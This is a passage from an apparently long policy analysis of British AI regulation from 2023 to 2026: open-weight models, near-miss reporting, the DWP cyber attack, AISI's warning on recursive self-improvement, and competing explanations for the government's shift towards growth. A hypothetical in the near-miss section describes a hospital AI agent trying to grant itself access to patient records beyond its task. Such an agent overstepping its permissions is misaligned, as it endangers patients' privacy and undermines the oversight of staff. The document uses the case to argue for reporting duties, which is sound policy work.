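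Ministers were meanwhile deflecting questions about an AI law. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, wrote to Narayan on 16 September. Narayan replied a week later that he had not sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation, and instead enclosed an article he had written for The Times. The same day, the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, where ministers weigh risk against growth (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026).

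Burnham also promised in September to put AI at the top of the agenda for Britain's 2027 G20 presidency.

### The measures of 12 October

Narayan set out the government's plans at Imperial College London's technology incubator. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) lists them, and most are promises to examine something:

- Extend two pilots in which frontier AI had helped officials find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in government systems.
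- Explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and to the rules around it, so that hospitals, utilities and other essential services are better protected from AI. The risks include loss of control.
- Look at how organisations could identify and report near misses.
- Have the NCSC and AISI work out how to respond to a major incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster and further than the emergencies governments usually plan for.
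- Support AI verification, meaning ways to check a developer's claims about how it built and tested a system. Details would follow in the coming months.

Near-miss reporting is the most interesting idea on the list. Suppose a hospital's AI agent for managing appointments tries to give itself access to patient records it doesn't need, and a technician stops it. The bill would require the hospital to report a serious cyber attack within 24 hours, but not this incident, because nobody attacked the hospital and no patient was harmed. Without a duty to report near misses, the next hospital to install the same agent may discover the problem only after it has done harm. The government has not said who would report, to whom, or how close to harm an incident would have to come. The definition would need to exclude trivial faults, which could overwhelm officials, without excluding the odd behaviour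 they most want to hear about.

If the hospital's agent ran on a downloaded Chinese model, the report would still let officials warn other British users, but they could not make the developer repair the copies already in use. The developer would probably have no duties under the bill, which is aimed at the organisations that run essential services and their suppliers.

The plan for agent incidents has a similar limit, because there may be no company that can shut down an agent running on open weights. Responders would then have to find the machine it runs on.

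Narayan told AI companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its control over the model on release, so this could be read as a warning against publishing any model that is dangerous without its safeguards. He didn't draw that conclusion, and his appeal had no legal force, though he said the government would legislate wherever necessary.

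### The business committee asks for more

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left over safety. MPs then put their evidence to staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, followed by AISI and government officials, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee also planned to judge the proposed changes to the cyber bill against what it heard.

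*Guardrails for growth*, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report of 18 November, gave open-weight models more attention than the government had that autumn. The committee wrote that Chinese developers were releasing more and more of these models, which businesses would find cheap and easy to adopt but which were hard to control after release. AI built abroad could therefore become embedded across the British economy while its makers stayed outside British jurisdiction. The MPs also cited MI5's threat update of 13 October, in which Ken McCallum described rogue actors' interest in using AI for reconnaissance, methods of attack and biological weapons.

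The committee identified ten gaps. Besides those concerning access to models, stopping a deployment and irreversible release, it found that the government had not defined which harms are acceptable, and that nobody independent verified companies' safety claims. Companies faced too few controls on using a model internally before release, and did not have to produce evidence of safety first or report incidents afterwards. The remaining two gaps concerned liability when something goes wrong and protection for whistleblowers.

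The missing definition of acceptable harm is probably the most important gap for open models, because a regulator with the power to stop a release would still need to know when to use that power. Ministers raised the question of thresholds for open release in February 2024 and never answered it.

The committee proposed combining five approaches: targeted rules, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for the public, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. Some suit open models much better than others. A duty to prevent harm works before a model is published, if a court can reach the developer. Criminal penalties for misuse apply to anyone in Britain, whichever model they downloaded, but the police still have to catch the offender.

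The MPs presented all this as a condition for growth. They cited OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over a decade, worth up to £38 billion a year in extra output. The committee argued that people would not adopt AI they did not trust, and that recent incidents had damaged trust. But millions of people use products they distrust when these are cheap and convenient. The OECD figures estimate what adoption might be worth and do not measure how much adoption depends on stronger safety rules.

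### The attack on the Department for Work and Pensions

On Friday 27 November somebody attacked the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays pensions and benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution, following a rehearsed plan. Regular payments continued, but people could not make new claims or update existing ones online. Burnham told senior MPs the following Monday that there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data.

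Burnham was slightly inconsistent about the role of AI. The Liaison Committee's official transcript, *Oral evidence* (2026), records him saying that the "speed and nature" of the activity indicated the use of AI tools, and a minute or so later that the government was "confirming" an AI-enabled attack. In the written announcement, the Prime Minister's Office went back to saying that the evidence suggested it. Speed is a reasonable clue, because an automated attacker can try many routes into a network at once, but it is circumstantial. Burnham did not say who was responsible or which model they used. Until investigators find out, nobody can use the attack as evidence against either open or closed models.

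Burnham ordered an urgent investigation, an expert-led review to find lessons for the rest of government, and a rapid check of every department's cyber defences.

The attack also exposed a gap in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which did not cover the government's own services. The government responded three days later with an amendment committing it to review whether the bill should cover them, quite a mild response to an attack on the department that pays the state pension.

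Burnham also told MPs that public bodies and companies had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the NCSC in November than in the previous six months combined. That is more than six times the monthly average for that period. He gave no figures, so the rise could be from a handful of cases a month or from hundreds. Victims can rarely be certain that an attacker used AI, and months of headlines about Mythos may have made them quicker to suspect it. Even so, a rise this large is hard to explain only by changes in how victims label attacks, and it fits what the NCSC had forecast.

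### The letter of 29 November

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on the Sunday after the attack about recursive self-improvement, the danger Hubinger had described in September. Burnham had the letter published on the Monday.

They wrote that AI companies were already using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They called it "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could ever build better AI with no human involved. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their view that safety techniques have "significant limitations". Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes their judgement that there is "no reliable evidence" that current techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

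De Zoete and Burnikell concluded from this that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though they said they "remain highly uncertain". They gave no probability or date.

They argued for acting anyway because clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might only become available "once it is already under way". The letter did not rest on speculation alone, since outsiders can check whether companies use AI to build AI and how much time it saves them. That weakens the objection that the same argument would justify alarm at any time, because missing evidence could always appear later. Most of the measures Burnham went on to propose would make such checks easier. The letter is a much weaker basis for something drastic, like halting development, which he did not propose.

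The risk of a company losing control of a self-improving model also moves the argument away from open release, because this would probably happen inside the company, before anyone has decided whether to sell access or publish the weights. The 2023 warning that nobody can recall published weights doesn't address that problem. Faster progress at the frontier would still affect open models later, by giving their developers more to copy.

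### Four principles and a compact

Burnham read parts of the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of select committee chairs, and told them he was drawing "a line in the sand". Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*, published a transcript of their exchange that evening. Burnham set out four principles for discussion with other countries:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and intervene.
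2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents rapidly.
3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks, and might work inside the laboratories to do so.
4. **AI for good.** The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and developers keep it from "bad actors".

Britain will try to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency. AISI is to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, where the United States hands over the presidency. At home, Burnham will chair a new AI Cabinet Committee to unlock the opportunities of AI while managing it safely. He had divided AI policy among several departments in July, and the committee may help by settling disputes between them.

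Byrne welcomed the principles, which resembled his own committee's recommendations, and then asked whether companies would accept them. He said Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the leading companies, including Anthropic, and that even they were becoming worried about how fast things were moving. He did not address the redactions. A company can, however, sincerely want guardrails in general and still redact evidence that embarrasses it.

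None of the four principles mentions open-weight models. The table shows how each main measure since April could affect these models. Most entries are inferences, because ministers did not discuss this.

| Measure | Could it affect open-weight models? |
|---|---|
| April letter to businesses | Only by making their misuse less likely to succeed |
| Possible changes to the cyber bill | Yes, where an essential service runs one; probably not for the developer |
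| Near-miss reporting | Same as above |
| Planning for incidents with AI agents | Yes, and these may be the hardest cases, with no company able to switch the agent off |
| Principle on control | Yes, but after release only the user can intervene |
| Principle on transparency | Yes. A developer can publish its test results along with its weights |
| Principle on independent verification | Yes, if the checks come before publication |
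| Principle on bad actors | Potentially a limit on publishing dangerous models |
| AI Cabinet Committee | It could take up the question; Burnham did not announce that it would |
| National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December | Probably through better defences |

### Can anyone keep published weights from "bad actors"?

The fourth principle, as officially announced, is the bland statement that AI should be built for science and medicine and "kept out of the hands of bad actors". Speaking to Byrne, Burnham was more specific, saying that developers should focus on how to "concentrate these models in the hands of good actors" and not make them available to bad ones.

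Taken literally, Burnham's wording describes a policy of selective access. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos in this way, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot choose who uses them. Applied to the most dangerous models, the wording would therefore rule out open release, which would be a bigger change than anything ministers had proposed since 2023. Burnham probably didn't mean to announce such a change, since the wording appeared in a subordinate clause, but it will matter to Meta and Mistral if AISI's standards repeat it.

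For weights that are already public, like those of GLM-5.2, the principle cannot apply to the model itself, but it could apply to what people need to use it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, though only at the right chokepoints. Advanced chips are an obvious candidate because the largest open models need a lot of them, but the US has far more control over that supply than the UK does. Some open models also run on personal devices, where chip controls are no use.

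Hosting companies are another candidate, and here a British law might have some effect, at least on those that do business in Britain. OpenAI has proposed that governments require the services that host and run models to secure the systems they control. A host could check customers' identities, as banks do, before letting them use a powerful model. OpenAI would gain commercially, since the burden would fall partly on cheap hosts of rival open models, but that doesn't make the proposal wrong. Determined criminals would find a way round identity checks, but many others would not bother.

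The principle could be most useful for models that nobody has released yet. A developer could follow the kind of staged release that DSIT recommended in 2023 and give defenders the model some months before posting the weights. But most of the developers who would need to agree are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable open models, and all four are Chinese.

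Someone would also have to decide who counts as a good actor. Banks, large software companies and government agencies would qualify easily. A small security firm, a university in a poorer country or a volunteer who maintains free software might not, even though the volunteer's code may run on half the world's servers. Restricting the best models to trusted users would also concentrate market power, which competition officials had warned about in 2024.

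### What carried on

Burnham's government left the main growth policies in place. None of its announcements on AI risk withdrew the £500 million committed to the Sovereign AI Unit, the agreements with American AI companies, or the plan to offer the Consult tool to every central department from 2027. In October the Cabinet Office still promised that AI would "drive good growth and reindustrialisation", and proposed using more frontier AI inside government as one of its security measures. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that he did not want to create a sense that "all is doom", and predicted huge gains in health research and productivity within a decade.

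The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached much the same view in September. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), describes an approach focused on the benefits for growth, with important steps against some risks, especially to national security. The committee was more concerned about what this approach left out, such as AI that profiles prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The measures of October and November did not obviously address this.

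Spending on safety did rise. The last Spending Review had provided £200 million, and the autumn Budget added £500 million for tests of frontier models, cyber defences that use AI, and better protection for councils, hospitals and schools. Much of this money will buy AI products, so the safety spending may also be revenue for the AI industry.

Matt Clifford, who wrote the Action Plan, also stayed close to the industry. He took a role at Anthropic that Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described as global lobbying, and he intended to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, much of whose research involves AI. In September, Onwurah told Narayan that this was a clear conflict of interest and asked whether there was any point at which it would no longer be enough for Clifford to step back from particular decisions.

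### What can Britain do alone?

Sceptics of a British approach have a strong case on open models, since Britain could keep out foreign model weights only with internet controls that no minister has proposed. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, made a broader version of this argument when he ruled out compulsory testing by Britain alone. Even Byrne's committee, which wants new laws, accepts that most leading developers are beyond the reach of British law. The September dispute showed that AISI's testing also depends on decisions made in San Francisco and Washington.

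Burnham more or less agrees. He told the MPs that Britain had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and that its job was to bring others together. Of the measures announced in 2026, only the Manchester Compact would bring the home governments of the main open-weight developers into the same talks, since the United States, China and France all belong to the G20.

It is doubtful that they would agree to anything on open weights. Hedlin argues that Washington should make safer open-weight models a national priority, because otherwise it will cede the global market for them to China. If American officials think that way, they will be reluctant to limit their own companies, and China has no obvious reason to give up a field in which it leads. A G20 text also needs every member's consent, so it tends to leave out whatever a single large member dislikes. The Bletchley Declaration did not mention open models,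 even though the best of them were much less capable then and there was less to lose by mentioning them.

Britain can take some steps without waiting for the G20 or seeking permission from Washington or Beijing. It can test each important open model as soon as it appears and tell hospitals and councils which ones to avoid. Peter Kyle declined to give such advice in 2025, saying that the test results would stay private. Britain can also set conditions for hosts that serve British customers and for the models that public bodies use. These steps would not stop a hostile state or a well-funded gang. Ministers had announced none of them by early December.

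## Which explanations of the shift fit the evidence?

Two causes explain most of the change of emphasis between late 2023 and early 2025. In July 2024, a new government that badly wanted economic growth turned to AI. Donald Trump's election that November then gave ministers a reason to postpone the law they had promised and to talk less about "safety". The other common explanations account for less, though some help explain why the law still has not appeared.

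Trump's election and DeepSeek's release of its R1 model, two popular explanations for the shift, both came too late to have started the growth agenda. The UK government's *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025) lists his review for the Action Plan as running from 22 July to 3 September 2024. Trump won on 5 November, and DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a week after ministers published the Plan. Trump's election could still have affected the Plan's final wording, because more than four months passed between the listed end of the review and publication, and no earlier draft is public.

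### A government short of money

If economic pressure caused the shift, we would expect it to have begun soon after the election. We would also expect ministers to have talked about AI mainly in terms of productivity, and to have avoided rules that might put off investors while keeping safety work that wouldn't.

Most of that happened. The UK government announced the review on 26 July 2024, three weeks after the election, in *AI expert to lead Action Plan to ensure UK reaps the benefits*. In it, the chancellor, Rachel Reeves, called growth the government's "number one mission", and officials cited an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could eventually raise British productivity by up to 1.5% a year. Clifford's terms of reference cover a competitive AI industry, wider use of AI, better public services, and the data, infrastructure and regulatory reform needed for adoption, but don't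 mention safety, national security or open models.

Ritchie and colleagues explain why AI was so attractive to Labour in particular. The party had promised the highest sustained growth in the G7, but it had also promised not to raise taxes on working people and had limited its borrowing. Earlier governments had spent a decade looking for efficiency savings. AI seemed to offer better services without extra money, and the Tony Blair Institute had predicted savings of up to £40 billion a year.

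Weak growth alone can't explain the change, because growth was also weak under Rishi Sunak. He put growth first in his March 2023 white paper and still held the Bletchley summit that November. Labour promised requirements for frontier developers in the same month it commissioned the Plan, so it evidently thought it could pursue both growth and regulation.

Peter Kyle's change of position may reflect his new role more than new evidence about risk. In November 2023, as Labour's technology spokesman, he called Sunak an "inaction man" for refusing to rush into regulation. In office, he spoke of approaching technology companies with "a bit of sense of humility", since some were outspending the entire British state on innovation. His job now included attracting those companies' investment, and he had not announced any finding that the models were safer than he had thought.

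### Washington

If Trump's election explains the shift, the changes should have come after November 2024 and mainly involved things his supporters disliked. The timing fits very well. Within about three months of the election, the bill slipped, Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, and AISI lost the word "safety" from its name. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Decoding the UK's AI Ambitions* (2025) described progress on the promised law as "stalled" by 23 January 2025. Ritchie and colleagues quote Kara Frederick, a conservative technology specialist who later worked for Trump, saying that "AI safety" was "radioactive in some very conservative circles". They tentatively suggest that AISI's new name reflected a wish to match an ally's language.

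But the delay began earlier. The King's Speech of July 2024 named no AI bill, even though Joe Biden was still president and American policy was more favourable to such a bill. Ritchie and colleagues think ministers may already have feared losing American investment.

Ministers may have aligned policy with what they guessed Washington wanted, rather than given in to pressure. No public evidence shows American officials asking Britain to drop the bill or rename the institute. Ministers had a choice, though it was not an easy one. A few days before the Paris summit, Chatham House's *Trump, Stargate, DeepSeek* (2025) asked whether Britain and the EU could lead on AI safety while Washington took a "comparatively brakes-off approach".

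Washington did apply direct pressure in September 2026, through the companies. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before AISI tested them, "because they're American companies". Trump's officials later reversed a request that developers not share new models with AISI before release, according to a Telegraph report relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). So the dispute over AISI's access that month was at least partly with Washington. This proves that an American administration can interrupt British testing, but it doesn't prove that one threatened to do so in early 2025.

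### Access to the models

AISI's dependence on companies for access to unreleased models is a poor explanation of why the emphasis changed. It gave ministers a reason not to antagonise the companies, but it began in 2023, when the government was most vocal about risk.

AISI's testing of models was also going badly before Labour took office. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (May 2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to give AISI the access it requested to their latest models. A Center for AI Safety newsletter relayed Politico's report that Google DeepMind had shared models before release but OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Even testers with access could usually only prompt a model and read its answers, without seeing the training data.

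The Ada Lovelace Institute concluded that Britain needed legal powers to demand access to models and block dangerous releases. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, agreed that Britain's position was weak but opposed such powers, because he feared that Britain would lose access to the models altogether if it tried to compel developers.

Cooperation between AI companies and testing bodies improved after ministers first put off the bill, which gave ministers more to lose. *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, September 2025) described OpenAI and Anthropic as building "cosier relationships with testing bodies". Dependence on access therefore does more to explain why ministers kept delaying the bill than why they first put it off.

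### The disaster that did not happen

Officials warned in 2023 of AI-assisted weapons and cyber attacks, and 2024 passed without a catastrophe. If the lack of a catastrophe had changed ministers' minds, official assessments would probably have become more relaxed.

Studies cited by Ritchie and colleagues gave some reason to relax. They suggested that models at the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023, could slightly improve an amateur's ability to carry out a biological attack but not an expert's. But OpenAI rated its newer o1 and o3 models a "medium risk" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the NCSC and AISI were also becoming more worried. Kyle cited AISI's findings about dangerous scientific knowledge in the same speech in which he renamed the institute.

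No minister has said on record that the lack of a disaster justified the change. More probably, a quiet year meant that delay did ministers almost no political harm. If somebody had used AI to shut down several hospitals in the autumn of 2024, postponing the bill would have been much harder.

### Lobbying, and Clifford's new job

Technology companies had access to ministers. *Dear Andy Burnham, a word about the government AI strategy*, a Computer Weekly article by former civil servant Emer Coleman, cites a Guardian analysis that counted more than 100 ministerial meetings with Google in the two years to October 2025. That period includes about the last eight months of Sunak's time in office and the nine months after the Plan came out. The total can't show whether access increased before the shift or what Google asked for.

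Clifford's investments raise a more specific concern. In March 2025, Democracy for Sale's *Revealed* published a list, obtained under freedom of information law, of his interests in nearly 500 technology companies, 449 of them held by Entrepreneur First, the investment firm he co-founded. An earlier article, Democracy for Sale's *Starmer's top AI advisor did not declare role at Hakluyt AI investment*, reported that his public register omitted an investment fund role he had apparently disclosed to DSIT, so the omission was the department's.

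DSIT's conditions barred Clifford from making new AI investments or taking part in public purchasing decisions, and required him to try to sell his stake in the AI company Faculty, which he did. But the published conditions apply to his job as Starmer's adviser, which began on the day the Plan came out. For the review itself, the terms of reference said only that officials would help him to identify and address conflicts.

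If Clifford's portfolio had shaped the Plan, the Plan would be expected to favour start-ups with public computing power, data and government contracts, and it does. That influence would not obviously explain a delay to rules for a handful of very large developers, and Clifford had urged ministers to settle those rules quickly.

In September 2026, Matt Clifford became Anthropic's managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America, according to The Stack's *UK's ARIA chair and former AI tsar joins Anthropic*. He planned to remain chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked how officials had assessed the conflict of interest and how they would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. Her concern was plausible because Anthropic had bought at least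 four start-ups that year, and ARIA's chair could see confidential information about British companies that Anthropic might want to buy (Darling, 2026, *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied on 18 September. McDonald (2026) gave this sequence:

- **31 July:** officials learned that Clifford intended to join Anthropic.
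- **August:** they agreed that he could stay at ARIA if he stepped back from decisions that might benefit the company and kept ARIA's information from being used to its advantage.
- **2 September:** his appointment became public. Onwurah wrote two days later.
- **6 September:** he decided to resign as ARIA's chair.
- **6 November:** his time as interim chair was due to end. Until then ARIA could agree no partnerships with Anthropic and had to report to the department every fortnight on how the safeguards were working.

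(Darling wrote that he would stay for six months, but Clifford's announcement also gave 6 November.) Onwurah called the resignation the right decision but said "important questions remain", as Jones (2026) reported in *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*. McDonald's reply left at least one open, since he didn't say when a conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve. Officials had judged Clifford's conflict manageable, and he resigned only after the criticism became public.

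The appointment is weak evidence about 2024, though. Clifford joined Anthropic twenty months after the Plan appeared and over a year after *Matt Clifford steps down as UK prime minister's advisor on AI* (Nugent, 2025) reported his departure from No 10. Nothing public suggests that he had the job in mind when he wrote the Plan.

Anthropic had also hired from Sunak's government, which was supposedly keener on safety. Sunak became a senior adviser to the company, and official advisers acknowledged a "reasonable concern" about unfair access and influence in the UK government's *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*. His former chief of staff also joined, according to the UK government's *Advice Letter Liam Booth Smith External Affairs Anthropic*. Anthropic may well gain influence by recruiting the prime minister who held the Bletchley summit, his chief of staff and the author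 of the growth plan, but that doesn't explain why one policy gave way to the other.

Technology companies also want different things. Limits on publishing model weights would have suited Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but compulsory testing would have burdened them. Meta had reason to oppose both. Ministers imposed neither, and their own departments mostly used closed models, so every company got something it wanted. Either successful lobbying or ordinary delay could have produced that result.

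### Did DeepSeek make Britain want open models?

A middle-sized country that builds few frontier models has a good reason to favour open weights, since nobody can switch them off. If that reason drove the shift, ministers should have become noticeably warmer towards open models after R1 and funded their use.

R1 did make an impression. The law firm HSF Kramer (2025) wrote that it had reignited the debate over open and closed AI. The Spectator's *How DeepSeek can help Britain* (2025), published eight days after the release, compared R1's reported cost of $6 million with more than $100 million for ChatGPT, though it acknowledged that this might be hype. A cost that low was attractive for a country with Britain's budget. Virdee, a research fellow at the British think tank Council on Geostrategy, wanted the country to become "a champion of open-source innovation" (in *How can Labour drive AI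 innovation in the UK?*).

Kyle's first reaction was more mixed. Walters, Maitlis and Goodall, in *DeepSeek*, quote him as calling the company's work "fantastic" and saying of Britain that "we should be doing it, and we will". He was praising what a small team had built, and said nothing about the value of publishing weights. He also warned that the model had censorship built in, and he had no plans to put the app on his phone. Within three weeks he was citing DeepSeek as an example of a security surprise and telling AISI to test models from any country. R1 seems to have encouraged both ambition and suspicion in Britain at about the same time.

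The UK wanted technological independence before R1 was released. The AI Now Institute traces British talk of "technological sovereignty" across party lines back to the dispute over Huawei's role in the 5G network. The Plan already proposed a body to support sovereign AI, as techUK's *The UK's AI moment* reported on the day the Plan was published. Liz Kendall, as technology secretary, later defined sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies" while continuing to use the best technology and welcome foreign investment, according to the news site DIGIT. That definition allows the use of American closed models, and government departments continued to use them.

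Free weights would also have solved only part of the problem. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) notes that some British data centre projects face fifteen-year waits for a grid connection, and that industrial electricity costs three times as much in Britain as in America. A department can still run a modest open model on its own machines, but the country would struggle to run the largest ones at scale.

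The independence argument therefore explains the £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit quite well, but not much of the government's attitude to open models. The clearest commitment to open models was a small fellowship that Meta paid for.

### What came first in 2026?

Official alarm returned after new capabilities appeared, which offers a second test of the explanations. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, and Keir Starmer's ministers warned businesses about such models before Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face that same month.

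He began with AI's opportunities rather than a warning. The Cabinet Office said his AI Taskforce was meant to unlock them for "growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". His team had reportedly been planning a new AI strategy before he took office, and Coleman quotes the Financial Times' account that the team saw the courting of American technology companies as a "geopolitical failure". The complaint, as she relays it, was that the policy had brought too little benefit and put Labour at odds with voters, which is a different worry from losing control of AI.

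A change of leader did not start the reversal. It may have made the reversal larger, since Starmer's ministers wrote a letter while Burnham proposed an international compact. But the danger also grew after Burnham took over, and nobody can say how Starmer would have responded to the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions.

This sequence gives some support to the idea that a quiet 2024 had made delay easy, because ministers moved when dangers became visible. It also fits the Washington explanation. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Americans had changed their attitude to AISI, and the government announced its new measures the next day. The Straits Times called the change a sign of a softer American stance on international safety work. Ministers had presumably prepared the measures well before then, but they were easier to announce that month.

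### The government's own account

Ministers deny that policy shifted from security to growth, saying the two were never opposed. *Liz Kendall's speech at Bloomberg* (2026) called AI the engine "of economic power and of hard power". When the government told Parliament about the Action Plan in July 2024, it was already promising both to support the industry and to "enable the safe adoption of AI".

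In the best version of this account, Britain can't dictate terms to American or Chinese developers, so it needs to be useful to them. AISI's expertise gets British officials an early look at new models, which helps them prepare for attacks. Cavanaugh and Singer argue that this privileged access supports growth as well as national security. They count more than 12,500 people in the British industry that checks AI systems, and think that strong companies and diplomatic leverage reinforce each other. Accidents would also be bad for business. Ritchie and colleagues compare the risk to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which did lasting damage to public trust in nuclear power. On this view, the government postponed legislation for security reasons, because a law might lose Britain its access to the models.

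Clifford's career fits the account. He says he designed the taskforce that became AISI and led the negotiations for Bletchley before he wrote the growth plan. He had also sat on AISI's advisory board since November 2023.

But the fact that two aims are compatible doesn't explain why ministers gave one of them more attention. When the government launched the Plan, it advertised "a marked move from the previous government's approach". Before the election, Labour had also believed that binding rules were compatible with growth. The claim that security and growth go together is often true, but it would have justified passing the bill in 2024 as easily as delaying it.

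### Ranking the explanations

The table puts the explanations in order of support and names a record that could move each one up or down.

| Explanation | What it explains best | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak growth and Labour's priorities | The Action Plan and its narrow terms of reference | Advice to Kyle in July 2024 on what the review should cover |
| Alignment with Trump | The bill's delay after November 2024 and AISI's new name | Dated drafts of the bill, and messages between London and the Washington embassy |
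| Dependence on access | Continued resistance to compulsory testing | AISI's agreements with companies, and anything companies wrote to ministers about the bill |
| No catastrophe in 2024 | The low political cost of delay | Risk assessments that officials sent to ministers that year |
| Industry influence | Possibly the preference for voluntary arrangements | Full minutes of ministers' meetings with companies |
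| Independence and DeepSeek | The Sovereign AI Unit | Briefings to ministers on R1 in January 2025 |

The order of the top two explanations is fairly secure, since growth policy came first and shaped what followed. The bottom two could easily change places. Industry influence is especially hard to rank, because successful lobbying might leave no more public trace than failed lobbying.

The draft bill would probably be the most useful evidence. If officials had a finished text in October 2024 and ministers shelved it a few weeks later, Trump's election would look decisive. If officials were still arguing about which companies the bill covered, the election may only have given them an excuse. Clifford's September 2024 draft of the Plan would be nearly as useful. If its passage on frontier regulation was firmer than the version published in January, that would suggest Washington affected the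 Plan after all.

Freedom of information requests can uncover some of this material, as the list of Clifford's investments shows, but departments can refuse to release policy advice or papers whose release might harm relations with another country. If nobody leaks the rest, historians will have to wait until it reaches the National Archives, normally after 20 years.
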